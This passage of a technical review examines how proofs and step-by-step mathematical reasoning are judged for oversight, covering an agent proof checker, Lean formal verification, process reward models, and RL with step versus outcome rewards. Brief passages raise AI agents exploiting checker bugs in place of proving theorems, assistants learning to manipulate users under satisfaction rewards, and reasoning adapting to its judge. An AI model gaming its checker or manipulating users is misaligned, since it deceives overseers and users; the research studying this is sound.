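One flawed proof that all three simpler pipelines accepted shows what the list of outside theorems can add. The proof uses the Euler characteristic, a number that describes a shape. For the surface of a cube, it is the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces. If one finite shape covers another exactly twice, its Euler characteristic is twice the other's.

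The proof extends the same doubling rule to a version of this number for infinite shapes, where the rule can fail. It correctly shows that a certain quantity must be 1 or −1, then uses the rule to derive that the quantity equals 0. It presents this contradiction as its result.

The shapes in the proof meet all of the false rule's conditions, and the deduction from the rule is valid, so only the rule is wrong. A judge that checks whether each conclusion follows from the statements before it can easily miss this error, especially if the rule resembles a familiar theorem. The full method requires a proof or a reference for the rule, and the rule can't be proved because it is false.

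The same strictness caused the three rejections of valid proofs. In two of these proofs, the agent objected to a step that divides by certain entries of a matrix, because the stated conditions allow those entries to be zero. Specialists assume they are positive in this setting. The third proof assumes that a group is linear (its elements can be written as matrices), which is conventional in the field but not true of every group that fits the description. The agent accepted this proof when Sun supplied the reference solution and the problem's initial conditions.

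These objections are false alarms by the experts' labels, but each identifies an unstated assumption that a reader from outside the field might want to know about. An overseer needs a few minutes of an expert's time to handle such an objection, provided that the agent reports which assumption is missing instead of just rejecting the proof.

Sun asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps in each proof, and this single whole-proof prompt gave the right result on all 21. This complicates the case for step-level checking. Sun suspects that Gemini may have learned from online discussions of the First Proof problems, which would help it recognize a correct line of argument without checking the details.

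Leaked data could have helped the other pipelines too. Sun discarded and repeated any run whose logs mentioned First Proof material, but logs don't record what a model learned in training. Gemini may also have been a better judge, or asking for flaws may work better than asking whether a proof is correct. A test on proofs written after the models' training would help separate these explanations. Until someone runs one, we can't conclude from the 21 proofs that research mathematics needs step-level judgment.

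### A sign error in published work

One wrong step can undermine several papers. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts describing mathematical results by an internal model on October 6, 2026, and withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended.

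A judge that reviewed either of the dependent papers alone, taking the construction as given, might have found every deduction valid. Asking for the source of each outside result might not have helped, because the source existed but was wrong. To catch the error, a judge had to check the step where the sign changed or follow the reference back to that step.

Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that software checks every step of a formal proof, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular program for this among mathematicians. If someone had translated the argument with the wrong sign into Lean, the program would have rejected the deduction that relied on that sign.

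Lean in effect applies the any-flag rule with a per-step catch rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of zero, apart from software bugs. At those rates, the length of a proof does not affect the accuracy of the verdict. Hales reports that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in September 2026, runs to 13 million lines. A judge that wrongly flagged one line in a million would almost certainly reject a sound proof of that length.

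Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, notes that about 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with Lean code and that the three withdrawn ones did not. This is weak evidence for Lean's value, because the three papers share a single error, and an error in a randomly chosen manuscript would more likely than not have been in one without code. The way Lean checks proofs is a stronger argument for using it.

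The main objection to formal proof used to be the amount of work it took. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. AI produced the 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers.

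The checker itself can contain bugs. A small program called the kernel checks every Lean proof, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in 2026 in the number of bugs people found in the kernel and similar checkers with the help of AI models. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving a theorem, but Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. The usual safeguard is to run a proof through several independently written checkers, which are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also wrote a checker that is itself formally verified, and mathematicians used it in November 2026 to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

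### Checking that Lean proved the right theorem

Even after Lean has accepted every step, someone has to judge whether the theorem in the code matches the one in the paper. Checking more steps can't answer this question because it concerns the record as a whole.

Xena gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the statement is false when a, b and c are all 0. Lean accepts the code as a well-formed statement, but no proof of it will pass. Lean can therefore expose a mistake that makes a theorem false, but it gives no warning if the mistake leaves a true statement weaker than the intended one.

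In the OpenAI release, about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. A reader who knew only that the paper had passed a Lean check could easily have assumed that the check covered the conjecture itself.

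Even if the two statements match exactly, the paper's own steps may be invalid. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the company wrote the manuscripts for an earlier set of ten results before its model formalized them. The model could repair a faulty step while formalizing a manuscript. Lean would then confirm the theorem, but the faulty step would remain in the paper for anyone who tried to reuse the argument.

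A mathematician who knows Lean can usually check a theorem's formal statement easily, but some statements depend on long chains of definitions. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that fix the statement's meaning. The blogger behind Xena has not met anyone who claims to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. The blogger thinks that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

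## Tests of trained step scorers

The meaning of a step score from a process reward model (PRM) depends on the model's training labels. The three common ways to make those labels can give opposite results for a false step that does not harm the final answer.

### Three ways to label a step

The first way is to have people mark the steps. Lightman and colleagues collected the best-known set of human labels, PRM800K, which has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 math problems. The labelers knew the final answer but had no reference solution. They marked a step negative if it was wrong or unreasonable, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and positive if it was correct and made progress. For about 95% of the labels, they stopped labeling a solution at its first negative step.

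Human labels are expensive, so the team mostly showed labelers solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current PRM, which must have missed an error in each. In a simulation with a large PRM as the labeler, one label chosen by a similar method was as useful as 2.6 randomly chosen ones. But only 14% of the solutions in PRM800K reach the right answer, so the dataset probably has few examples of right answers reached through a false step.

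Labeling steps with rollouts, which are sampled continuations of a partial solution, takes less annotation work because it requires only the correct final answer. A step's soft label is the share of rollouts that reach this answer. Its hard label is 1 if at least one rollout reaches it and 0 otherwise.

*From Static to Dynamic* (2025) trains a PRM directly on soft labels, on the grounds that a value near 0.5 preserves the uncertainty about a step. However, such a value may only mean that the problem is hard. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Alibaba's Qwen team compared soft labels with hard labels. The two worked about equally well on raw data, but hard labels worked much better after the team filtered out unreliable examples.

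The third way is to have a language model mark the steps. The Qwen team did this for 860,000 solutions that it had also labeled with rollouts, then kept only those where both methods put the error in the same place, about 40%. A PRM trained on this subset located errors about as well as one trained on all the model-written labels.

### How a false step gets a high label

Suppose a shop has 12 boxes of 15 pencils and sells 30 pencils, and a solution begins "12 × 15 = 170". A model continues this solution eight times. In three continuations, it subtracts 30 from 170 and answers 140. In the other five, it rechecks the multiplication, gets 180, and gives the right answer, 150. The false step therefore gets a soft label of 5/8 and a hard label of 1.

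If a solution to an olympiad problem begins with a valid step but only one continuation in eight succeeds, the step's soft label is 0.125. A PRM trained on soft labels would therefore learn to score the false multiplication far above this valid step. If no continuation succeeded, the valid step would also get a hard label of 0.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard rollout labels with human labels on part of PRM800K. The two sets of labels agreed on 61% to 67% of steps, depending on which model wrote the continuations. Using a bigger model didn't improve agreement, which was 63% with a general-purpose model of 32 billion parameters and 66% with a mathematics model of 1.5 billion. A stronger model is more likely to finish a valid partial solution, but it is also more likely to correct one that contains an error.

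A step score can thus mean either "this step is true" or "success is still likely from here". The Qwen team uses the term PRM only for the first kind of scorer and calls the second a value model. A value model can catch a corrupted step only if the corruption makes the right answer less likely, so it would miss the cancelled sixes in 16/64. A scorer that judges truth should catch both that step and the false multiplication, whatever steps follow.

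The team trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each kind of label to see how much the labels matter. The table gives the results on ProcessBench, whose hardest set is Omni-MATH, and on a test of choosing the best of eight solutions.

| Training labels | Solutions | Right answer chosen from eight | Balanced F1, ProcessBench | First errors located, Omni-MATH | Sound solutions accepted, Omni-MATH |
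|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 | 12.1% | 54.4% |
| Language model | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 | 22.3% | 95.4% |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 | 29.8% | 86.3% |

The scorer trained on human labels located errors best, with less than a third of the data. The scorer trained on rollouts rejected nearly half of the sound Omni-MATH solutions, as expected of a score that falls when success is unlikely. On grade-school problems, where a valid step nearly always leads to the right answer, the rollout-trained scorer did best of the three, with a balanced F1 of 74.0.

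The difference is greatest for errors in solutions that reach the right answer. ProcessBench has 521 such solutions. The published rates imply that a 7B scorer trained on Math-Shepherd, a public set of rollout labels, located the first error in 19 of them. The same model trained on human labels located it in 174. The team's largest scorer, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, trained on labels that both automatic methods agreed on, located it in 342.

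### The first large comparison with outcome labels

Lightman and colleagues made the comparison that did most to popularize PRMs. They used models built on GPT-4 and tested the scorers with best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N solutions to a problem, the scorer picks one, and a program checks the chosen solution's final answer.

The large PRM was trained on PRM800K. The outcome reward model (ORM) used for comparison was trained on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, about ten times as many solutions in total as in PRM800K. The PRM picked a correct answer 78.2% of the time when choosing among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems. The ORM did only slightly better than taking the most common answer, and the PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the PRM scored 72.9%, the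 ORM 63.8% and the most common answer 61.3%.

The two training sets contained different solutions, so the PRM's advantage might not have come from its step labels. A second experiment removed this problem by using the large PRM in place of human labelers. Small reward models learned from identical solutions with one of three kinds of label:

- a label for each step up to the first error
- one label for the whole solution, "correct" only if the large PRM accepted every step
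- one label for whether the final answer was right

Step labels gave the best results at every size of training set, and final-answer labels the worst. Lightman and colleagues call both kinds of single label "outcome supervision", but the one that depends on every step is closer to a whole-trajectory judgment. Because the step labels stopped at the first error, they added only the error's location to that judgment. The experiment is therefore good evidence that knowing where an error is helps a scorer learn, although the test measured only whether final answers were right.

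An earlier comparison on grade-school problems found little difference between step labels and outcome labels. Lightman and colleagues attributed this to the amount of data, since in their results a few step labels worked about as well as many outcome labels.

The large PRM also missed subtle errors. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to Alice's. The task is to find the probability that both bags end up with one ball of each color. The solution counts 5 × 6 = 30 possible pairs of moves, but only five ways to exchange balls of the same color, one per color, and answers 1/6. The PRM accepted the count of five, which is wrong because Bob has two balls of the color that Alice gave him and can return either. There are ten ways, so the answer is 1/3.

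### Choosing a good solution and finding a bad step

As with the score-combining rules, a scorer can do well in best-of-N selection just by giving right answers higher scores. Detecting invalid reasoning behind a right answer does not improve its results, and may worsen them if the scorer then gives a higher score to a wrong answer whose error it missed.

Selection is also easier because the scorer only has to rank solutions to the same problem. An overseer flagging a single record needs a threshold that works across problems. A value model might give 0.3 to a valid step in a hard problem and 0.6 to a false step in an easy one, so no threshold would classify both correctly.

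Two models from the Qwen team were almost equally good at selecting answers but scored very differently on ProcessBench. Choosing from eight solutions, the 72B ORM picked a right answer 68.9% of the time and the 72B PRM 69.3%. On ProcessBench, where the ORM had to score each partial solution separately, its balanced F1 was 38.9 and the PRM's was 78.3. The three kinds of label in the earlier table rank in opposite orders on the two tests, but their selection scores differ by only a point, and taking the most common answer did better than all three, at 66.2%.

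The team argues that tuning PRMs for best-of-N selection pushes them towards judging the final answer. In four publicly available PRMs, the last step scored lowest in more than 40% of solutions, a much higher proportion than in the team's own PRMs. The last step usually states the answer, and the lowest score has the most influence on which solution wins when the selection rule takes the minimum or the product of the step scores. Selection with the four public PRMs therefore often depended on the answer, as it does with an ORM.

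Tuning may be only part of the explanation. The rollout method labels the last step only by whether the answer is right, because nothing remains to be written. A PRM trained on these labels therefore learns to judge the outcome at that step before any tuning.

### From ProcessBench to harder proofs

ProcessBench directly tests how well a judge locates errors. Zheng and colleagues had mathematicians label its 3,400 solutions, giving them reference solutions and instructions that described four kinds of error: mathematical (such as a miscalculation), logical (an invalid deduction), conceptual (a misapplied idea) and completeness (a missing condition or justification). The annotators did not record which kind they found, so the benchmark can't show whether a judge consistently misses one of them. Many of the errors come early, often within the first six steps.

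The table compares trained scorers with language models prompted to find the first error. Scores are balanced F1, and the average covers all four problem sets.

| Judge | Type | Grade school | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | PRM, rollout labels | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | PRM | 70.8 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | PRM, human labels | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
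| GPT-4o | Generative critic | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Generative critic | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM, filtered labels | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| o1-mini | Generative critic | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

Zheng and colleagues suggest that critics have an advantage because they can reason before they judge. Reasoning first helps only if the model is good enough. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 19.9 as a critic and 56.5 after training on PRM800K, so a small model may be much more useful as a trained scorer than as a critic.

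Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the best PRM in the table, saw its balanced F1 for locating the first error fall from 78.3 to 37.3 on Hard2Verify, though that was still the highest score of any PRM there. Harder problems explain only part of the drop, because the model scored 71.1 on olympiad-level problems in ProcessBench.

The source of the solutions may matter more. The PRM was trained on solutions by Qwen models, which also wrote many of the solutions in ProcessBench. Hard2Verify's solutions come from stronger models, such as GPT-5, that write in a different style and probably make subtler errors. The benchmark's labels are also strict, and it has so few sound solutions that the 37.3 is a rough figure. Even so, an overseer who relied on the ProcessBench score would have greatly overestimated how well this PRM could check a leading model's proofs.

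PRMBench is another benchmark of step-level errors. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) point out in *EST-PRM* that such benchmarks measure whether a scorer finds errors, but not whether its scores stay the same when harmless features of a solution change.

### Repairing the labels

Xie and colleagues keep the rollout method but try to remove its mistakes. First, a language model checks whether each successful continuation explicitly corrects the step in question. If so, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. In the pencil example, all five successes would become failures, and the label for "12 × 15 = 170" would drop to 0.

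This correction doesn't help when no later step repairs the error. If a continuation leaves the cancelled sixes uncorrected and answers 1/4, the false step keeps its perfect label.

The second stage deals with the remaining noise. The team trains a PRM on the corrected labels and has it score the training steps again. Where its score and the label differ by more than a set amount, the score replaces the label. The team then retrains the PRM and repeats the process. This works only if strong disagreement usually means the label is wrong, and it can't fix a label when the PRM makes the same mistake.

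Scorers trained on the same 128,000 solutions had an average balanced F1 on ProcessBench of 30.4 with the original labels, 44.3 after the first stage of label cleaning (the published catch and acceptance rates imply about 47) and 57.4 after both stages. On Omni-MATH, the share of first errors located rose from 12.9% to 32.9%. Label cleaning alone produced a large improvement, but the final 7B scorer still scored below the Qwen team's 7B PRM from 2025, which reached 73.5 after training on about twelve times as many solutions.

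Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, change what the scorer predicts. For each step, it estimates a break probability (the chance that the step adds an error to sound reasoning) and a repair probability (the chance that it fixes an earlier error). If p is the probability that the reasoning was sound before the step, then afterwards it is:

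p × (1 − break) + (1 − p) × repair

Suppose the score p is 0.98 before a false step with a break probability of 0.90 and a repair probability of 0.05. The score falls to about 0.10. If the next step corrects the mistake, with a repair probability of 0.90 and a break probability of 0.02, the score returns to about 0.91. An overseer who looked only at the last score would miss the false step, but the high break probability still marks it.

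The scorer is trained on a fifth of PRM800K and a larger set of solutions labeled only as right or wrong. The right-or-wrong labels can make it less accurate, because training on a right answer normally lowers its break probabilities and raises its repair probabilities along the whole solution. Training on the 16/64 record would thus lead it to miss the error of cancelling the sixes. Gan and colleagues reduce this risk by using examples that a language-model judge had already filtered. They report an average gain of 5.6% over Qwen2.5-Math-PRM when the scores guide a search for solutions. This gain measures success at solving problems, which a scorer can improve without getting better at locating errors.

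### Sensitivity to style and to logic

A good scorer's score should change when the logic changes, but not when only the wording does. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) altered ProcessBench solutions or their questions and measured how much two PRMs' scores changed, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Change | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
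| Make the steps wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Change the question's numbers but not the solution | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an unsupported assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Wording did not affect either scorer's scores, nor should it have. The scorers differed on logic, and Skywork's scores barely changed in response to the unsupported assumptions. Qwen's score dropped by nearly the full amount for some of these solutions and hardly moved for many others, a split that its average does not show. Tiwari and colleagues also paired solutions with unrelated questions, but their text and summary table conflict on which scorer was more sensitive to the mismatch.

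They conclude that current PRMs work mainly as "fluency detectors". That seems too strong for the Qwen scorer. Changing the numbers in the question left the solution exactly as fluent but lowered the solution's score by 0.85. The results fit better with a scorer that checks some relations between statements and misses others. Relying on such a scorer can still be dangerous, because its average score doesn't show which errors it misses.

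Shihab and colleagues tested three structural changes on 4,687 solutions, about half of which had an error planted in the middle. They added redundant steps, reordered steps that don't depend on each other, and added confident phrases such as "clearly". None of these changes should affect whether a solution is correct. The table shows the correlation between each judge's scores and the correctness of the final answer, and how much each change reduced it. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

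| Judge | Original correlation | Lost to added steps | Lost to reordering | Lost to confident wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| Skywork PRM | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 0.020 |
| DeepSeek PRM | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| Llama 3 8B, as a critic | 0.340 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.006 |

A fifth PRM, from RLHFlow, began with a correlation of only 0.10, so it had little correlation to lose. Confident wording had a small effect on every judge. Added steps and reordering did more harm, and which of the two was worse depended on the PRM. The critic was the most stable judge, though it began with a lower correlation than the four PRMs in the table.

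Added steps raised the Qwen scorer's result by more than a tenth for 48% of solutions, which seems to conflict with its indifference to wordiness in the other test. But Tiwari and colleagues changed the wording inside steps and took the lowest step score, whereas Shihab and colleagues added whole steps, and their analysis assumes an average over steps. If a solution has k steps with a mean score of r, and someone adds m steps with a mean score of q, the average changes by:

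m / (k + m) × (q − r)

If a solution has ten steps, nine scoring 0.95 and one false step scoring 0.10, the mean score is 0.865. Adding five restatements that each score 0.95 raises the mean to 0.893 but leaves the minimum at 0.10. Part of this weakness may therefore come from averaging the scores rather than from how the PRM scores individual steps.

The reordering result also needs some caution. Three annotators checked a sample of altered solutions and found that 11% of the reordered ones no longer made sense. Shihab and colleagues removed the invalid cases they found, but the annotators saw only 500 solutions across all three types of change, so some invalid ones may remain, and a lower score for those would be justified. The test also counts a solution as correct if its final answer is right, so it treats false steps in such a solution as sound.

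### Training a scorer against an error writer

Training a second model to produce errors can expose a scorer to subtler ones. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025), a generator rewrites valid steps from reference solutions while a PRM learns to spot false steps. The generator gains a point when the PRM accepts a false step, gets nothing when the PRM catches it, and loses a point if the rewritten step is still correct. The PRM gains a point for each right verdict and loses one for each wrong one. Half of its training steps are unaltered, so it can't succeed by rejecting everything.

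The errors became harder as training went on. On a die-rolling problem, the generator first miscounted the odd faces, and later took a plain average of probabilities where the problem needed a weighted one. The method produces a steady supply of planted errors without human labelers, but the PRM trains only on the kinds of mistake the generator tends to make, a usual weakness of planted errors.

The labels also depend on an automatic rule that judges whether a rewritten step is still correct by comparing its wording, numbers, names and order of operations with the reference. This rule could reject a valid step that takes a different route or accept a false one that closely resembles the reference.

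Juneja and colleagues used the PRM to guide four language models on five sets of mathematics problems. They report that it raised final-answer accuracy by an average of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest rival PRM. Averaging the scores in their main table, with each set weighted equally, gives a gain of about 2.3 points. On a subset of PRM800K, the PRM's step labels also matched human labels more often than its rivals' did.

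One example from Juneja and colleagues concerns an expression whose numerator and denominator both become zero at x = 1. A solution cancels the common factor, substitutes 1 and gets the expected answer. The new PRM flagged the cancellation as division by zero, and the rival accepted it. Juneja and colleagues count this as catching a subtle error. They would be right if the problem was to find the expression's value at x = 1, where it is undefined. If the problem was to find the limit as x approaches 1, which is more likely for a calculus problem with a definite answer, the cancellation is valid and the flag was a false alarm.

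The PRM often failed to notice when a solution used a theorem whose conditions weren't met. It accepted one solution that applied the alternating series test to a series whose terms don't alternate between positive and negative. It also accepted the use of Jensen's inequality, a rule about averages of curved functions, on a range where the function curves the wrong way. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their 8-billion-parameter generator seldom managed to write such errors, so the PRM had little chance to learn to recognize them.

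## Training experiments with step rewards and outcome rewards

Developers also use judges' verdicts to train the models that write the reasoning. This training affects what later records contain, including how much of a model's reasoning an overseer can see.

### From verdict to reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several solutions to a problem, each solution earns a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded solutions more likely. The usual outcome reward is:

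R = 1 if the final answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong

If a judge instead gives the n steps rewards of r₁, r₂, …, rₙ, the solution earns their sum:

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

The training method also determines how much credit each step gets. Suppose a pupil must find 16/64 of 200 and add 10, and simplifies the fraction by cancelling the sixes. A judge scores each valid step 1 and the invalid one 0. The table shows the credit each step gets under the outcome reward and under three ways of using the step rewards.

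| Step | Outcome reward | Step's own reward | Own and later rewards | Sum for the whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I need 16/64 of 200, plus 10" | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| "Cancel the sixes: 16/64 = 1/4" | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| "A quarter of 200 is 50" | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| "50 + 10 = 60" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The outcome reward gives the invalid step as much credit as the others. Crediting each step with only its own reward singles out the invalid one. Many methods also count later rewards, because an early step can affect what follows. With these methods, the learner can still learn that cancelling is worse than a valid simplification, which would have earned 3 from that point on instead of 2.

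The last column matters because several recent experiments add up or average the step rewards and then apply the result to the whole solution. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each solution with others to the same problem and gives all its steps the same credit:

credit = (R − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

If the pupil's solution is the only right one of four, its outcome credit is about +1.7 and the others get −0.6 each, so training makes the cancelling more likely. If the other three solutions simplify the fraction properly but get the final addition wrong, all four have a step sum of 3. Their step credits are therefore all zero, and the model learns nothing from the group.

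A sum also favors long solutions, since every trivial valid step adds a point. An average reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it, because extra valid steps still dilute a bad one.

### Similar answers, different reasoning

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of training on word problems. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, they trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K's grade-school math problems. For outcome supervision, they gave the model five worked examples, had it write 96 solutions to each problem and trained it on those with the right answer, over several rounds. For process supervision, they trained it to imitate the human-written solutions in the dataset.

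At test time, each model generated 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. For each model, people then checked the steps of 200 solutions that reached the right answer.

| Training | Answer chosen by | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
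| Right answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Five examples, then reinforcement learning against an ORM | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning against an ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning against a PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows show the best-known result. The two models gave almost the same number of wrong answers, but the right answers of the model trained only on right answers had wrong steps behind them nearly twice as often (19.8% against 11.4%). These rates are noisy because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both raters had to agree on an error and 31.7% if one were enough, and the 11.4% would range from 4.8% to 18.0%.

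One problem given to the outcome-trained model was to find how many face masks a man uses in two days if he uses six a day. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got the right answer, 12. Training on final answers does not penalize a nonsensical step like this when the answer is correct.

The process-supervised model received complete human solutions and no rewards, so this comparison isn't a clean test of step rewards. The last two rows are closer to one. For the PRM version, the model wrote 96 candidates for each step and the PRM picked one before the model continued, so each step was credited separately. This did no better than reinforcement learning against an ORM. However, the PRM started as a copy of the ORM and learned from only 1,560 human-labeled solutions, so the two may have been very similar.

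Although the ORM was trained only on outcome labels, its predictions matched step labels more closely. After each step it predicted whether the final answer would be right, and these predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with the actual outcomes 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a valid step was easier for the ORM than working out the answer. They warn that this result may not hold in other domains, because in grade-school mathematics a false step seldom leads to a right answer. Zheng and colleagues found wrong steps in half the solutions to olympiad problems that reached right answers, so outcome labels on such problems would probably teach an ORM much less about whether steps are valid.

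Uesato and colleagues also give a safety argument for step rewards. An assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction may learn to steer them towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. If users instead rate each action separately, and each action is rewarded only for its own rating, training does not favor this kind of manipulation, because an action gets no reward for its effect on later ratings. The argument fails if later rewards count too, and it requires people who can recognize a good action without waiting for its results.

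### Five reward mixes on a very small model

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, varied the reward and kept the rest of the training the same. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, on GSM8K with GRPO. Their process reward is an average:

process reward = steps that match the reference solution / all steps

A step matches if its calculation gives the expected intermediate value, and a penalty applies to solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. The full reward mixes this with the outcome reward, using a weight w between 0 and 1:

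R = w × process reward + (1 − w) × outcome reward

They tested final answers on 1,319 problems and, for four of the models, examined the reasoning on 45 of those problems. Reasoning counted as valid if it had no contradictions, unsupported jumps or similar faults.

| Process weight w | Right answers | Valid records (of 45) | Average difference in length from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 33.1% | 56% | 3.0 steps |
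| 0 (outcome only) | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 steps |
| 0.1 | 49.3% | – | – |
| 0.5 | 57.4% | – | – |
| 0.9 | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 steps |
| 1 (process only) | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 steps |

The process-only model gave the most correct answers but had the fewest valid records. GPT-4o, which classified the errors, often found contradictions in that model's long solutions, while the outcome-only model mostly made faulty derivations and arithmetic errors. In Palandye and colleagues' results, process-only training produced fewer valid steps and solution lengths further from the reference, the opposite of what their abstract says.

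A small amount of outcome reward seems to have helped a lot. With a process weight of 0.9, 27 of the 45 records were valid instead of 10, and accuracy was less than three points lower. The difference in valid records is too large for the choice of questions to explain, but each model comes from a single training run, and another run might have turned out differently. The same caveat applies to the result at a weight of 0.1, where accuracy was lower than with no process reward. The untrained model's 33.1% isn't a fair baseline for the gains, because that model had to answer without reasoning first.

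The process reward in this experiment also compares numbers rather than assessing reasoning. The pupil's cancelled sixes would earn full marks for producing 1/4, as would the sentence about two days in a day if the reference also multiplied six by two. A valid solution by another route could earn nothing. Because GRPO applies one average to the whole solution, the model gets no signal about which of its steps matched. The extra ten points over outcome-only training may therefore come from partial credit on problems that the model can't yet solve, rather than from feedback on where it went wrong.

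### Keeping step scores subordinate to the answer

A process reward model can give a high score to fluent reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes PROGRS, a method that limits how much reward such a solution can get.

For each problem, the model writes a group of solutions, and a fixed PRM gives each one an overall score S. PROGRS does not change the scores of solutions with right answers. It subtracts the average S of the group's wrong-answer solutions from the score of each wrong-answer solution. It then multiplies the result by a fixed weight and adds it to the outcome credit from GRPO.

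In one of its examples, the task is to find the largest value of (wx + xy + yz) / (w² + x² + y² + z²) for positive numbers. The model assumed all four numbers were equal and answered 3/4, but the true maximum is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The rest of the solution was orderly, and its PRM score was 0.736. The wrong solutions averaged 0.643, so this one received a bonus of only 0.093 before weighting.

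Rezaei Ravari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model in this way. Using eight solutions per problem during training, the model solved 74.9% of MATH-500 problems, while outcome-only training with sixteen solutions per problem reached 69.7%. On the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, the scores were 59.0% and 52.0%. The benefit of the subtraction is less clear, since a version without it scored the same on the 2024 AIME.

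The PROGRS paper argues that the subtraction leaves the average direction of training unchanged and only reduces random variation. That would be true if PROGRS subtracted the same amount from every solution, but it subtracts only from the wrong ones. This widens the gap between right and wrong answers and pushes the model further towards right answers, so part of the improvement may come from a stronger outcome reward.

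PROGRS calculates a solution's score, S, by grouping the step scores in threes, lowering the score of any group whose scores vary widely, and averaging the groups. For oversight, S has nearly the same weakness as a plain mean, because a right answer reached through a false step still scores almost as well as one with no false steps. If 17 of 18 steps score 0.95 and one scores 0.10, S is about 0.86, compared with 0.95 if every step scores 0.95. The tests measured final answers, so they don't show whether the trained model's steps became more valid.

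Experiments on models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters can show that a reward design has a particular fault, such as encouraging long and contradictory solutions, but not how large the effect would be in a leading model, which makes fewer mistakes and corrects more of them. Both experiments also used problems with answers that a program can check, where outcome rewards work best and the learner gets the exact totals that the theorem by Jia and colleagues assumes. Neither experiment covers training where no exact outcome is available, which is where step judgments should be most useful.

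### Reasoning that changes to suit its judge

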